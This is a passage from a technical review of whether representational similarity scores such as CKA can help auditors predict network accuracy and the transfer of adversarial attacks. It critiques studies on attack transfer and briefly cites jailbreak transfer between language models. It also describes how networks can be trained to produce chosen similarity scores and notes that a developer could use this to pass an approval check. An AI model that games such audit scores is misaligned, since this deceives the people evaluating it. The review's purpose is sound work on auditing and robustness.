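Yadav found a positive correlation for image classifiers, while Yu and colleagues found lower dimension in better models. Both can be right, because they measured different kinds of dimension. A good classifier may gather images of each class into a tight cluster, which gives a low local dimension, and spread its thousand clusters over many directions, which gives a high effective dimension.

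### Whether alignment adds anything

None of the studies in this section tests whether alignment improves on these predictors, which take less compute. Yadav did not measure alignment with other networks. Yu and colleagues measured alignment, dimension and size, but they report only how each relates to accuracy, not how much alignment adds to the other two. Ciernik and colleagues compared CKA with gaps in accuracy but did not compare it with output agreement as a predictor.

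The test would not be hard to run on an existing collection. One would predict each model's accuracy from its size, number of layers, effective dimension and agreement with the reference, then add the alignment score and see whether the predictions improve. The test should leave out one whole family at a time and predict its accuracies from the other families. Otherwise the score could appear to help only because it distinguishes relatives of the reference from other models, and the auditor could have looked up that family's usual accuracy.

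## Collections of pretrained models and transferred attacks

A tester can also run transferred attacks between all the networks in a public collection and check whether they succeed more often between similar networks. Twenty networks give 380 combinations of surrogate and target. If similarity predicted transfer across all of them, the auditor could estimate which surrogates are dangerous to the candidate without running any attacks on it.

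### Twenty networks and fourteen attack settings

Klause and Bunzel ran this test on the 20 image classifiers whose CKA grids they had computed. They wanted to help designers estimate a new network's vulnerability by comparing it with existing networks. The classifiers ranged from AlexNet (2012) to much deeper networks such as DenseNet-201. The CKA scores between pairs of networks, each averaged over all layer pairs, had a mean of 0.45. The most similar pair was SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks for mobile devices.

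The attacks came in seven targeted settings and seven non-targeted ones, where any wrong label counts. These are the average success rates on other networks, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Attack | Non-targeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, an iterated form of FGSM | 46% (19) | 75% (12) |
| FGSM | 64% (22) | 83% (7) |
| Auto Conjugate Gradient | 89% (6) | 89% (5) |
| Carlini–Wagner, fewest pixels changed | 92% (3) | 93% (3) |
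| Carlini–Wagner, shortest perturbation | 93% (3) | 93% (3) |
| DeepFool | 92% (3) | – |
| Spatial transformation | 94% (3) | – |
| Square | – | 94% (3) |
| Boundary | – | 94% (3) |

The last three are black-box methods, which use only the outputs of the network they attack. The average success rate across all attacks ranged from 68 per cent against SqueezeNet to 87 per cent against a large RegNet. By these figures, larger and more complex networks were easier to fool, and attacks created using smaller ones transferred better.

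Klause and Bunzel then took each network in turn as the surrogate and correlated its similarity to the other 19 with the success of each attack on them. They measured similarity with both CKA and their Diagonal Box Similarity, and used four kinds of correlation. Similarity showed some correlation with success when the surrogate was AlexNet, a VGG or a DenseNet, but none when it was a ResNet or RegNet. No attack had a consistent correlation across all networks. They found no visible pattern in the cases with correlations above 0.8, and attributed the high values to small differences in success. With AlexNet as the surrogate, for example, success varied by only seven percentage points between targets.

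Chance alone would produce some high correlations. Twenty surrogates and 14 attacks give 280 correlations, each based on 19 targets. With so few targets, one in twenty pairs of unrelated quantities has a Pearson correlation above 0.46 or below -0.46, which would be about 14 of the 280.

Klause and Bunzel also used absolute values, so a high figure could mean that similar networks were harder to fool. This may have happened with AlexNet, which has few layers. They found that networks with very different numbers of layers tend to be less similar, and that attacks succeed more often against large networks. Attacks would therefore often succeed most against the networks least similar to AlexNet.

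In the first-order formula for transfer, similarity could at best serve as a proxy for gradient alignment, not for the target's sensitivity. Subtracting each target's average success rate before computing the correlations should therefore give a better comparison, because it would remove most of the differences in sensitivity. Klause and Bunzel do not report such an analysis.

### What the success rates measure

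The figures in the table may not be success rates in the usual sense. Klause and Bunzel do not define success, and they do not say which images they attacked or how large a perturbation they allowed.

Attacks succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average against the network they were made for, where they should normally work best, yet ten of the 14 transferred settings had higher success rates. Targeted PGD also succeeded much more often than non-targeted PGD, although its task is harder. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks had some of the highest rates, although they look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which leaves little margin for fooling a different network.

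All three oddities among the transferred attacks would make sense if the table showed the share of images that the target still classified correctly. Non-targeted PGD would then be the most damaging attack, the smallest perturbations would hardly transfer, and AlexNet and SqueezeNet would have the lowest figures because they are the least accurate of the 20 networks on ImageNet. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain the 87 per cent for direct attacks, which would have to be a different quantity. If it is correct, the large networks were more robust, but the absolute correlations would stay the same.

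Other figures conflict too. The text gives 75 per cent as the lowest success rate of non-targeted PGD on any network, which is impossible if the average is 46 per cent. The 14 averages by attack have a mean of 85 per cent and the 20 averages by target have a mean of 80 per cent, but the two means should agree if they cover the same results. The ranking of networks by vulnerability is therefore unreliable until someone repeats the experiment with a stated definition.

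### The decision tree that was over 90 per cent accurate

The paper's main result is that a decision tree predicts the success rate of some transferred attacks with over 90 per cent accuracy. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about their inputs, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases with the same answers. Here the inputs were the two networks' similarity score and the number of layers in each. Klause and Bunzel trained the tree on a random 80 per cent of the cases and tested it on the rest. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one percentage point of the measured success rate.

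| Attacks in the group | Predictions within one point | Reduction in squared error, compared with always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 96% | 99% |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 91% | 98% |
| Black-box, non-targeted | 74% | 95% |
| FGSM, targeted | 28% | 69% |
| All targeted attacks | 8% | −2% |
| All non-targeted attacks | 4% | −25% |

By the paper's own measure, the tree predicts the success rates of the black-box attacks better than a constant guess does. Always guessing the average would be within one point in only about 23 per cent of the targeted black-box cases and 17 per cent of the Carlini–Wagner ones. The differences the tree picked up are real but small, because the success rates hardly vary. Their standard deviation is three points, so the constant guess is typically wrong by about three points, and the tree by about 0.3. The auditor would hardly act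 differently on a success rate of 94 per cent than on one of 91.

The more serious problem is that the tree can distinguish individual networks by their number of layers, which is probably different for nearly every one of the 20. The split was random, so almost every network in the test cases also appeared in the training cases. If attacks on SqueezeNet have low success rates in the training cases, the tree can predict a low rate for SqueezeNet in the test cases, whatever its similarity to the surrogate.

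The tree may have been able to repeat some answers from its training data. The 96 per cent accuracy matches 146 correct predictions out of 152, which is a fifth of the 760 cases produced by 380 combinations of networks and two attacks. The two targeted black-box attacks, Square and Boundary, had the same average success rate and the same standard deviation. When the test set contained the Boundary result for a surrogate and target, there was an 80 per cent chance that the training set contained the Square result for the same pair, with identical inputs. If the two attacks gave nearly equal results, the tree could predict one by repeating the other. The non-targeted black-box group appears to contain only one attack, so this could not happen there, and its accuracy was 74 per cent.

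The poor results for larger groups are equally hard to interpret, because the tree's inputs, as Klause and Bunzel describe them, do not include the attack. For the same two networks, the tree therefore has to make the same prediction for non-targeted PGD, which averaged 46 per cent, and DeepFool, which averaged 92 per cent. Its predictions would be poor even if similarity perfectly predicted the success of each attack.

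Klause and Bunzel do not report two tests that would show what similarity contributes: training the tree with and without the similarity score, and testing it on a network after excluding every pair that involves that network from the training data. The auditor needs the second test because the candidate is a new network whose vulnerability nobody has measured.

They are more cautious in the body of the paper than in the headline. They found no pattern in the tree that would explain its accuracy, and they note that SqueezeNet is most similar to MNASNet, although attacks between the two had one of the lowest success rates. They conclude that the result may hold only for certain types of attack and that the correlations they found are not consistent across architectures.

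### Feature vectors on a shared map

Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) report a clearer relation in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*. They compared five classifiers pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The comparison used images from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), RESISC45 (aerial photographs) and SI-Score (objects pasted onto varied backgrounds).

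Their measure uses UMAP, an algorithm that draws points from a high-dimensional space on a flat map and tries to keep near neighbours together:

1. Both networks process the same images, and each produces a feature vector of 1,280 to 2,048 numbers per image.
2. UMAP learns a two-dimensional map from the surrogate's vectors.
3. The tester pads shorter vectors with zeros and places the target's vectors on the same map.
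4. The tester measures how far apart the two clouds of points are.

For the last step, Dale and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance. With $A$ and $B$ for the two clouds, it is

$$H(A,B)=\max\Big\{\max_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\|a-b\|,\ \max_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}\|a-b\|\Big\}$$

This is the longest distance from any point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other. They divide it by the diagonal of the map, so 0 means the clouds coincide and 1 means they are as far apart as possible.

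To obtain working classifiers, they trained a new output layer for each network on each set of images. They then made FGSM examples with $\epsilon$ = 0.03 on each network and measured how accurately the others classified them. They report a moderate correlation of 0.56 between shared features and successful attacks.

The sign of this correlation appears to be wrong. Dale and colleagues measure an attack's success by the accuracy that the target retains under attack. They first state, correctly, that a lower value means a more successful attack, but they treat high values as successful in their main result. The correlation between distance and retained accuracy was about −0.57, so networks that were closer on the map kept more of their accuracy, and attacks transferred less well between them.

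But the reversed result is not good evidence against the proposal either, because it comes almost entirely from differences between the three sets of images. Their appendix lists distance and accuracy for 53 combinations of surrogate, target and image set. Separating the sets gives these values, calculated from the published figures:

| Images | Combinations | Average distance | Average accuracy under attack | Correlation of distance and accuracy |
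|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 0.69 | 37% | −0.14 |
| RESISC45 | 16 | 0.46 | 72% | 0.04 |
| SI-Score | 17 | 0.27 | 93% | 0.39 |
| All | 53 | 0.49 | 65% | −0.57 |

Distances and attack damage were both large on Fashion-MNIST and both small on SI-Score. Within each set, the relation nearly disappears. Only SI-Score shows a noticeable correlation in the direction the proposal predicts, and with 17 combinations, a correlation that large arises by chance about one time in eight.

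The measure has two weaknesses. The projection compares the networks' vectors position by position, although the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Dale and colleagues also assume that the networks organise their features in the same way. In a check with five VGG-19 networks trained from scratch, they found that the structure of the map carried over, but they judged this by eye.

The Hausdorff distance also ignores which points belong to the same image. If the surrogate places shirts at one end of the map and shoes at the other, and the target does the reverse, the two point clouds can coincide. The distance is then zero, even though the networks place every image differently.

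### Transfer as the measure of similarity

The relation can also be used in the opposite direction. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, treat successful transfer as the definition of similarity. Their score, *similarity by attack transferability* (SAT), is

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\log\max\Big\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big(\mathbb{1}[A(x_B)\ne y]+\mathbb{1}[B(x_A)\ne y]\big)\Big\}$$

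Here $X$ is the set of images that both networks classify correctly, $y$ is the correct label, and $x_A$ is an adversarial example made on network A. Each bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the network is fooled and 0 otherwise. The small constant $\varepsilon_s$ is there only to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If 20 per cent of A's examples fool B and 10 per cent of B's examples fool A, the average is 15 and the score is log 15, or 2.7. The maximum score is log 100, or 4.6.

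Hwang and colleagues applied this to 69 ImageNet classifiers, with 5,000 images and PGD attacks of 50 steps that changed each pixel by at most 8/255. All 69 had accuracies between 79 and 83 per cent, so large differences in accuracy could not distort the comparison. They also compared networks of a single design that differed only in how they were trained. The brackets convert each average score back into a typical share of successful attacks:

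| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S, a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as learning without labels | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average score between the 69 different designs was only 2.73, which corresponds to about 15 per cent, so attacks transferred far more often between networks of the same design. When Hwang and colleagues divided the designs into 13 components, the basic type (convolutional network, transformer and so on) affected the score most. The first layers, which receive the image, affected it about as much as other basic components such as the activation function.

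These results support the claim about shared weaknesses much better than the two earlier studies do. They also cast further doubt on the success rates of over 90 per cent that Klause and Bunzel report for attacks transferred between different designs, although the two groups used different networks and attacks. An auditor who tests only with attacks made on an unrelated design can miss most of the danger, because the success rate could be several times higher if an attacker knows or guesses the candidate's architecture and trains a copy.

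These results do not show that comparing hidden activations would predict transfer, because Hwang and colleagues did not compare SAT with CKA or any similar measure. An auditor could easily predict how transfer varies with network design without such a measure, since the candidate's files reveal its architecture. To add information, a similarity score would have to explain differences in transfer among networks with the same design, or among networks with different designs.

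Output agreement might not predict transfer very well either. Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of every pair of the 69 networks and measured how much this reduced errors on ordinary images. More similar pairs improved less, which suggests they made more of the same mistakes. But the correlation across the 2,346 pairs was only −0.32, so shared errors on ordinary images and shared adversarial weaknesses seem to be largely separate.

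SAT also counts robustness to attacks as difference between networks. Identical networks reach its maximum of 4.6 only if every attack fools the network it was made on, and adversarially trained networks resist some attacks. The ten-step robust network of Nanda and colleagues resisted attacks on about 64 per cent of the images it classified correctly. Under the same attack, an exact copy would have a SAT of log 36, or 3.6, with the original, which is lower than the SAT between two ordinary ResNet-50s with different starting weights. Hwang and colleagues found an average SAT of 3.15 among five adversarially trained networks of the same design. They attribute this to the different methods of adversarial training, but resistance to the attacks may also have lowered it.

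SAT does not indicate how accurate a network is, because it counts only images that both networks classify correctly. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, a network that had completed 20 of its 180 rounds of training already had a SAT of 4.46 with its final version. The partly trained network's errors on clean images did not lower the score.

For a new network, Hwang and colleagues suggest making adversarial examples only on that network and testing them on the existing ones. Scores from this one direction had a correlation of 0.82 with scores from both directions. This shortcut suits a researcher who wants to place a new design among known ones, but the auditor needs to know how often examples made on existing networks fool the candidate, which the shortcut doesn't measure. The auditor could make those examples once and reuse them for every later candidate. Testing a candidate would then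 mean running it once on each stored image, which would work even if the auditor could see only its outputs.

### Choosing surrogates by their similarity to the target

The usefulness of a stored set of attacks depends on its surrogates, and nobody can test every possible surrogate. Cox and Bunzel propose choosing them by their CKA similarity to the target. They start from the idea that each network has its own region of adversarial examples, and that attacks transfer where two regions overlap. Finding these overlaps directly is infeasible, so they use similarity as a substitute. Surrogates similar to the target should share much of its region, while dissimilar ones should cover parts that the similar ones miss.

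With $M_p$ for the network under test and $S_i$ for the available surrogates, they define two groups:

$$M_1=\{S_i:\mathrm{CKA}(S_i,M_p)\ge r_1\},\qquad M_2=\{S_i:\mathrm{CKA}(S_i,M_p)\le r_2\}$$

They suggest about 0.55 for $r_1$ and 0.35 for $r_2$. The tester should use at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group. A regression on the results would then estimate the risk from transferred attacks in general.

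Cox and Bunzel report no experiment. They take the thresholds from the range of scores in Klause and Bunzel's study, which they also cite as proof that CKA can predict the success of black-box attacks. That study's positive result applies mainly to the decision tree, which has problems. The attacks it groups as black-box also use only the surrogate's outputs. An attacker who owns the surrogate can use its gradients, and the study's predictions were mostly poor for gradient attacks such as PGD and FGSM.

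Other studies give some support to the assumption that similar networks share more adversarial examples. The results for retrained copies in the study by Hwang and colleagues fit this assumption, if copies of one design also have similar activations. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026) links the transfer of attacks to representational similarity in 20 language models with publicly available weights.

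The suggested thresholds would be hard to use. CKA between pairs of the 20 networks had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so both thresholds are two standard deviations from the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about four of the 190 pairs would fall beyond each threshold, and most networks would have no surrogate in the similar group. The thresholds also apply only to CKA averaged over all layers. In the last hidden layer, even the ordinary and robust networks of Nanda and colleagues, with a CKA of 0.54, would almost count as similar.

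The formal rule also uses only each surrogate's similarity to the target. Two surrogates with low scores could be almost identical to each other, in which case the second would add little. The tester should also compare the surrogates with each other to cover more of the target's weaknesses.

One could test the proposal by attacking each of a set of targets with surrogates chosen by CKA, the same number chosen at random, and one from each family of designs. If the CKA group produced no more successful attacks than the other two, CKA would not be worth computing. Existing evidence on transfer supports using a surrogate with the candidate's own design and a slightly robust one like those of Springer and colleagues, and neither choice requires CKA.

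## Where the measures fail across architectures, sizes and probe sets

A similarity score is useful to the auditor only if it responds to differences that affect a network's behaviour and ignores those that don't. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked this on networks whose behaviour they had already measured:

1. Collect layers that differ in a known way, such as their depth or the random seed of the network.
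2. Measure what each one can do, for instance how accurately a new linear readout on it classifies sentences.
3. Take the best performer as the reference and record how far each of the others falls short of it.
4. Compute each layer's distance from the reference and correlate the ranking by distance with the ranking by shortfall.

This is close to the auditor's task, because the reference is the best network in the collection.

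Most of their networks were versions of BERT, a transformer that processes text. In one experiment, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and tracked how accurately a readout could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Accuracy was 80 per cent with the full layer, and guessing gives 50. The table shows how much they had to delete before each measure gave a larger distance than it did between two BERTs that differed only in their random seed.

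| Measure | Components deleted | Readout accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the damage until the readout had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. PWCCA has the opposite weakness. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of two BERTs with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same BERT, although the seed had little effect on readout accuracy and depth had a large one. Both faults arise because CKA gives too little weight to low-variance directions and the CCA family gives them too much. The Procrustes distance gives them an intermediate weight and was often close to the best measure in each test.

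### Twenty-four measures and no overall winner

ReSi, a benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, extends this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). In two of its six tests, the known answer comes from the networks' predictions, and in the other four it comes from how the researchers trained or built the networks.

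| Test | What a good measure should show |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Networks with similar accuracy are more alike |
| Individual answers | Networks that give similar answers are more alike |
| Random labels | Networks trained with the same share of false labels form a group |
| Shortcuts | Networks that rely equally on a planted clue to the label form a group |
| Augmentation | Networks trained on equally altered inputs form a group |
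| Layer order | Nearby layers of a network are more alike than distant ones |

No measure was best everywhere. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, the variant of nearest-neighbour overlap that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number in either list. The next table gives some of the results for ResNet18, an image classifier, and then for BERT. The accuracy column contains rank correlations. In the other two columns, 1 means that the measure separated the groups perfectly.

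| Measure | Accuracy | Random labels | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.36 / −0.06 | 1.00 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.38 |
| Procrustes | 0.21 / −0.14 | 0.72 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.43 |
| PWCCA | −0.02 / −0.33 | 0.81 / 0.27 | 0.99 / 0.32 |
| Jaccard | −0.11 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 0.64 |
| GULP | 0.02 / −0.36 | 0.89 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.30 |

For ResNet18, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.36, the highest of all 24 measures. The test is hard because it compares ten networks that differ only in their seed and so have similar accuracies. But the auditor also wants to distinguish a good digit classifier from a slightly worse one. On image classifiers, several measures are much better at detecting large differences in training, such as the use of random labels. The same measures did far worse on BERT, so a measure that works well on one kind of network may not work well on another.

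ReSi also doesn't test the case an auditor is most likely to face, in which the reference and the candidate have different architectures. It ranks the measures separately for each architecture and compares only the last hidden layers, except in the test of layer order.

### How one photograph can decide the score

A single unusual input can supply most of a layer's variance and so dominate CKA. Suppose the reference's layer has nine uncorrelated directions of equal variance over the auditor's two hundred photographs, and the candidate's layer is an exact copy, so CKA is 1. If a smudge on one photograph then moves that photograph's position in the candidate's layer by twenty times the typical distance from the centre, CKA drops to about 0.17, even though the other 199 positions are unchanged.

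Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derive the value that CKA approaches as a group of inputs moves further and further away from the rest:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\to\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs in the group, $\bar x_S$ is their average position before the move, and $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared distance of all inputs from the centre. $D$ is the layer's effective dimension, which Yadav used. If the group is one photograph out of two hundred, at a typical distance from the centre, and $D = 9$, the limit is 3/199, or about 0.015.

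An outlier can also make unrelated layers look similar. Two unrelated layers of the kind just described have an expected CKA of about 0.04. If the same smudged photograph lies twenty times the typical distance from the centre in both layers, CKA rises to about 0.88, even though the layers have nothing in common except that outlier.

CKA grids of large networks sometimes contain a block of many layers that resemble each other. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces these blocks to a small number of visually similar images that activate all of the layers in the block very strongly. In one training run, removing the top 1 per cent of these images eliminated the block. An auditor could check for this effect by leaving out the few photographs with the largest activations and recomputing the score. If the score changes a lot, it reflects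 those photographs more than the network.

### Changing the score while the answers stay the same

A shift in a layer's activations has no effect on a network's answers if the next layer gives no weight to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues tested a related case on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images and moved those of one class away from the rest, without crossing a linear classifier's boundaries between the classes. As the distance grew, the CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly zero, yet the same linear classifier still labelled over 90 per cent of the images correctly from either set.

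Irrelevant noise has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong noise spread over many neurons can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. By its calculation, CKA is then at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of directions the original layer uses and $P$ is the number of inputs. With nine directions and 200 photographs as inputs, this limit is about 0.21.

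Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce whatever CKA scores they chose. With $M_{ij}$ for the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ of one network, they minimised

$$L_{\text{distill}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\log\cosh\big(M_{ij}-M_{ij}^{\text{target}}\big)$$

The first term penalises changes in the network's answers, and the second penalises departures from the chosen grid. During training, the researchers lowered $\lambda$ whenever accuracy fell too far and raised it otherwise. The original network classified 85.9 per cent of test images correctly. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent when they pushed all layers towards maximum similarity and 85.4 per cent when they pushed them towards minimum similarity. They also produced grids that looked like a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. The altered grids also appeared on test images, which the procedure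 had not used.

These experiments changed the similarity between layers of one network. A developer with access to the reference and to images like the auditor's could probably use the same method to raise a candidate's similarity to the reference. If similarity scores became a condition of approval, the auditor would have to keep the reference secret, or at least choose one at random from several. Davari and colleagues say they don't want to cast doubt on all uses of CKA, since many networks may never undergo such shifts. They advise particular caution when the training procedure is unknown, as it is for the auditor.

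A high score can also be uninformative when nobody has tampered with the network. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 with one trained to memorise random labels and with an untrained one. In the early layers, CKA between the classifier and each of the other two was fairly high, although the networks' convolution filters looked completely different and the classifier's early layers were more useful to a readout. Images with similar pixels often stay close together even after passing through random weights. The auditor could measure this effect by comparing the reference with an untrained network of the candidate's design. Only the part of the candidate's score above that level can reflect what the candidate has learned.

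### Wide layers and small probe sets

CKA also has a positive bias when the layers have many neurons and the probe set is small. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for two unrelated layers of independent neurons with equal variance. It simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_1+N+1}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{P_2}{P_2+N+1}}$$

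where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the numbers of neurons and $N$ is the number of inputs. The formula gives these values:

| Neurons in the two layers | 10 inputs | 200 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 60 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 100 and 600 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 2,048 and 2,048 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

With 200 photographs, widening the candidate's layer from 60 to 600 neurons would raise the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.50 even if neither version had anything in common with the reference network.

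The bias is usually smaller in real networks because their neurons are correlated, so the effective dimension replaces the number of neurons in the formula. Two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 9.8, like the last layer of Yadav's ResNet18, would score about 0.05 on two hundred photographs. Yadav's added noise raised the effective dimension to about 229, at which two unrelated layers would score 0.53 on the same number of photographs.

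Ordinary CKA can be misleading on real data such as brain recordings, which are noisy and have many measured points. Murphy and colleagues compared layers of ResNet18 with recordings from people who had looked at the same 720 images. They then shuffled the recordings, pairing each with the wrong image. CKA fell only slightly, so most of the apparent similarity had nothing to do with the images.

The bias comes from the diagonal of the table of inner products. A diagonal entry is the inner product of an input with itself, which is always positive and grows with the width of the layer, so two tables with large diagonals look alike whatever the other entries are. The corrected estimator sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring to match. With $K_{ij}$ for the inner product of inputs $i$ and $j$ in the reference, $K_{ii}=0$ and $n$ inputs, it computes for every $i\ne j$

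$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{lj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}K_{kl}$$

and leaves $\tilde K_{ii}=0$. After the same steps for the candidate's table $L$, the debiased score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

The measure ranges from −1 to 1. In the experiment with brain recordings, it was about zero for shuffled data and positive for the primary visual cortex when the images were in the right order. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses a version that processes the inputs in small batches because storing the activations of wide networks for a whole dataset takes too much memory.

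The correction removes the average bias but not the effect of chance. In the four-input toy case, the debiased score averages exactly zero over all 24 orders of G's inputs, where ordinary CKA averaged 0.39. But the correct order still scores 0.99, and four of the 24 orders give that value, so a random order has a one in six chance of matching the correct order's score. The number of inputs needed depends on the version of CKA. Ciernik and colleagues tested this on their collection of vision models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), an earlier version of their study. Linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 ImageNet images, while a version that responds mainly to close neighbours needed 30,000.

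### Shuffling the inputs to find the chance level

Gröger and colleagues offer a correction that works for any measure and needs no formula for its bias:

1. Compute the score with the inputs in the same order for both networks.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, which breaks the pairing but leaves each layer's width and variances as they were. Compute the score again, and repeat this 200 times.
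3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score so that everything up to the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If the candidate scores 0.65 and the threshold is 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.35/0.70, or 0.5. A tester who reports the best pair of layers must apply each shuffle to all layers of the network at once, then search for the best pair again. Gröger and colleagues show that calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still favours deep networks. The auditor could carry out the whole procedure on stored activations, without running either network again.

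They used it to recheck the claim by Huh and colleagues that language models align more closely with vision models as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images with matching text, and took the best pair of layers each time. Some layers had eight times as many neurons as there were inputs. The table shows how strongly each alignment score correlated with the capability of the language model:

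| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Much of the trend in CKA and Procrustes therefore came from the larger size of the more capable models. The trend in nearest-neighbour overlap remained. A version of CKA that responds only to very close neighbours showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues take this as a sign that the models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that comparing CKA with neighbour overlap confounds scale (global or local) with what is compared (distances or relations), because the two measures differ in both. It therefore tests relations and distances separately at each scale.

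When a layer has eight times as many neurons as there are inputs, the threshold can be so high that a real but moderate similarity barely exceeds it. The calibrated result therefore doesn't rule out global convergence. Gröger and colleagues claim only to have found little evidence of it.

Passing this test shows the auditor only that two networks have something in common. Two digit readers that respond only to the thickness of the pen stroke would pass it easily. The shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the two hundred photographs came from ten people with twenty digits each, handwriting style would group the photographs by writer, and the auditor would have to restrict the shuffles to those that preserve the groups.

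### Matched neurons in larger models

Scores based on individual neurons also change with model size. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted matching neurons in pairs of models of about the same size from different families. The language models had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and the vision models had 80 million to 5 billion. The team ran about 10 million tokens of text or 50,000 generated images through both models in each pair and kept the neurons that were each other's best match.

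The number of matches $R$ followed a power law in the average number of neurons $x$:

$$R=c\,x^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

Larger models have more matched neurons, but because $\alpha$ is below 1, these make up a smaller share of the total. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a fiftyfold increase. With $\alpha$ = 0.6, the number of matches grows about tenfold over this range, and their share falls to about a fifth of what it was in the smallest model.

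Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for neurons. A network represents more features than it has neurons, so only the most useful features have a neuron largely to themselves, and these features recur in other networks. The remaining neurons each respond to a mix of features, and the mix differs between networks. As models grow, the number of less useful features increases faster than the number of features with their own neuron. The matched neurons also become more selective, and more of them respond to specialised material such as computer code.

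The same matching procedure produced few matches in untrained networks and no trend with size, so the power law does not come from the procedure alone. But the matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matched neurons may be only weakly correlated.

The share of matched neurons is lower between two large, capable models than between two small, weaker ones. If an auditor used this share as a score, a pass mark derived from small networks would be too strict for large ones. The study paired only models of similar size, so it doesn't show how a large candidate would score against a small reference.

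### When the candidate has a different design

When two networks have different architectures, the tester has to decide which layers correspond and what to record from each layer. In convolutional layers, some testers treat every activation as a separate neuron, while others first average each channel over all positions (pooling). In transformers, testers usually record either one special token that summarises the input or the average over all tokens. Gröger and colleagues used the special token for their vision models and the average for their language models.

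Pooling can change the score considerably. Suppose a layer's channels are uncorrelated and each covers 49 positions, a grid of seven by seven. The table gives the calculated CKA between this layer and its own pooled version:

| Correlation between positions within a channel | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |

After pooling, a layer can look completely different from its unpooled version or almost identical to it, depending on how much the positions vary together. If the reference's software pools its last layer and the candidate's doesn't, a low score may reflect only the difference in pooling.

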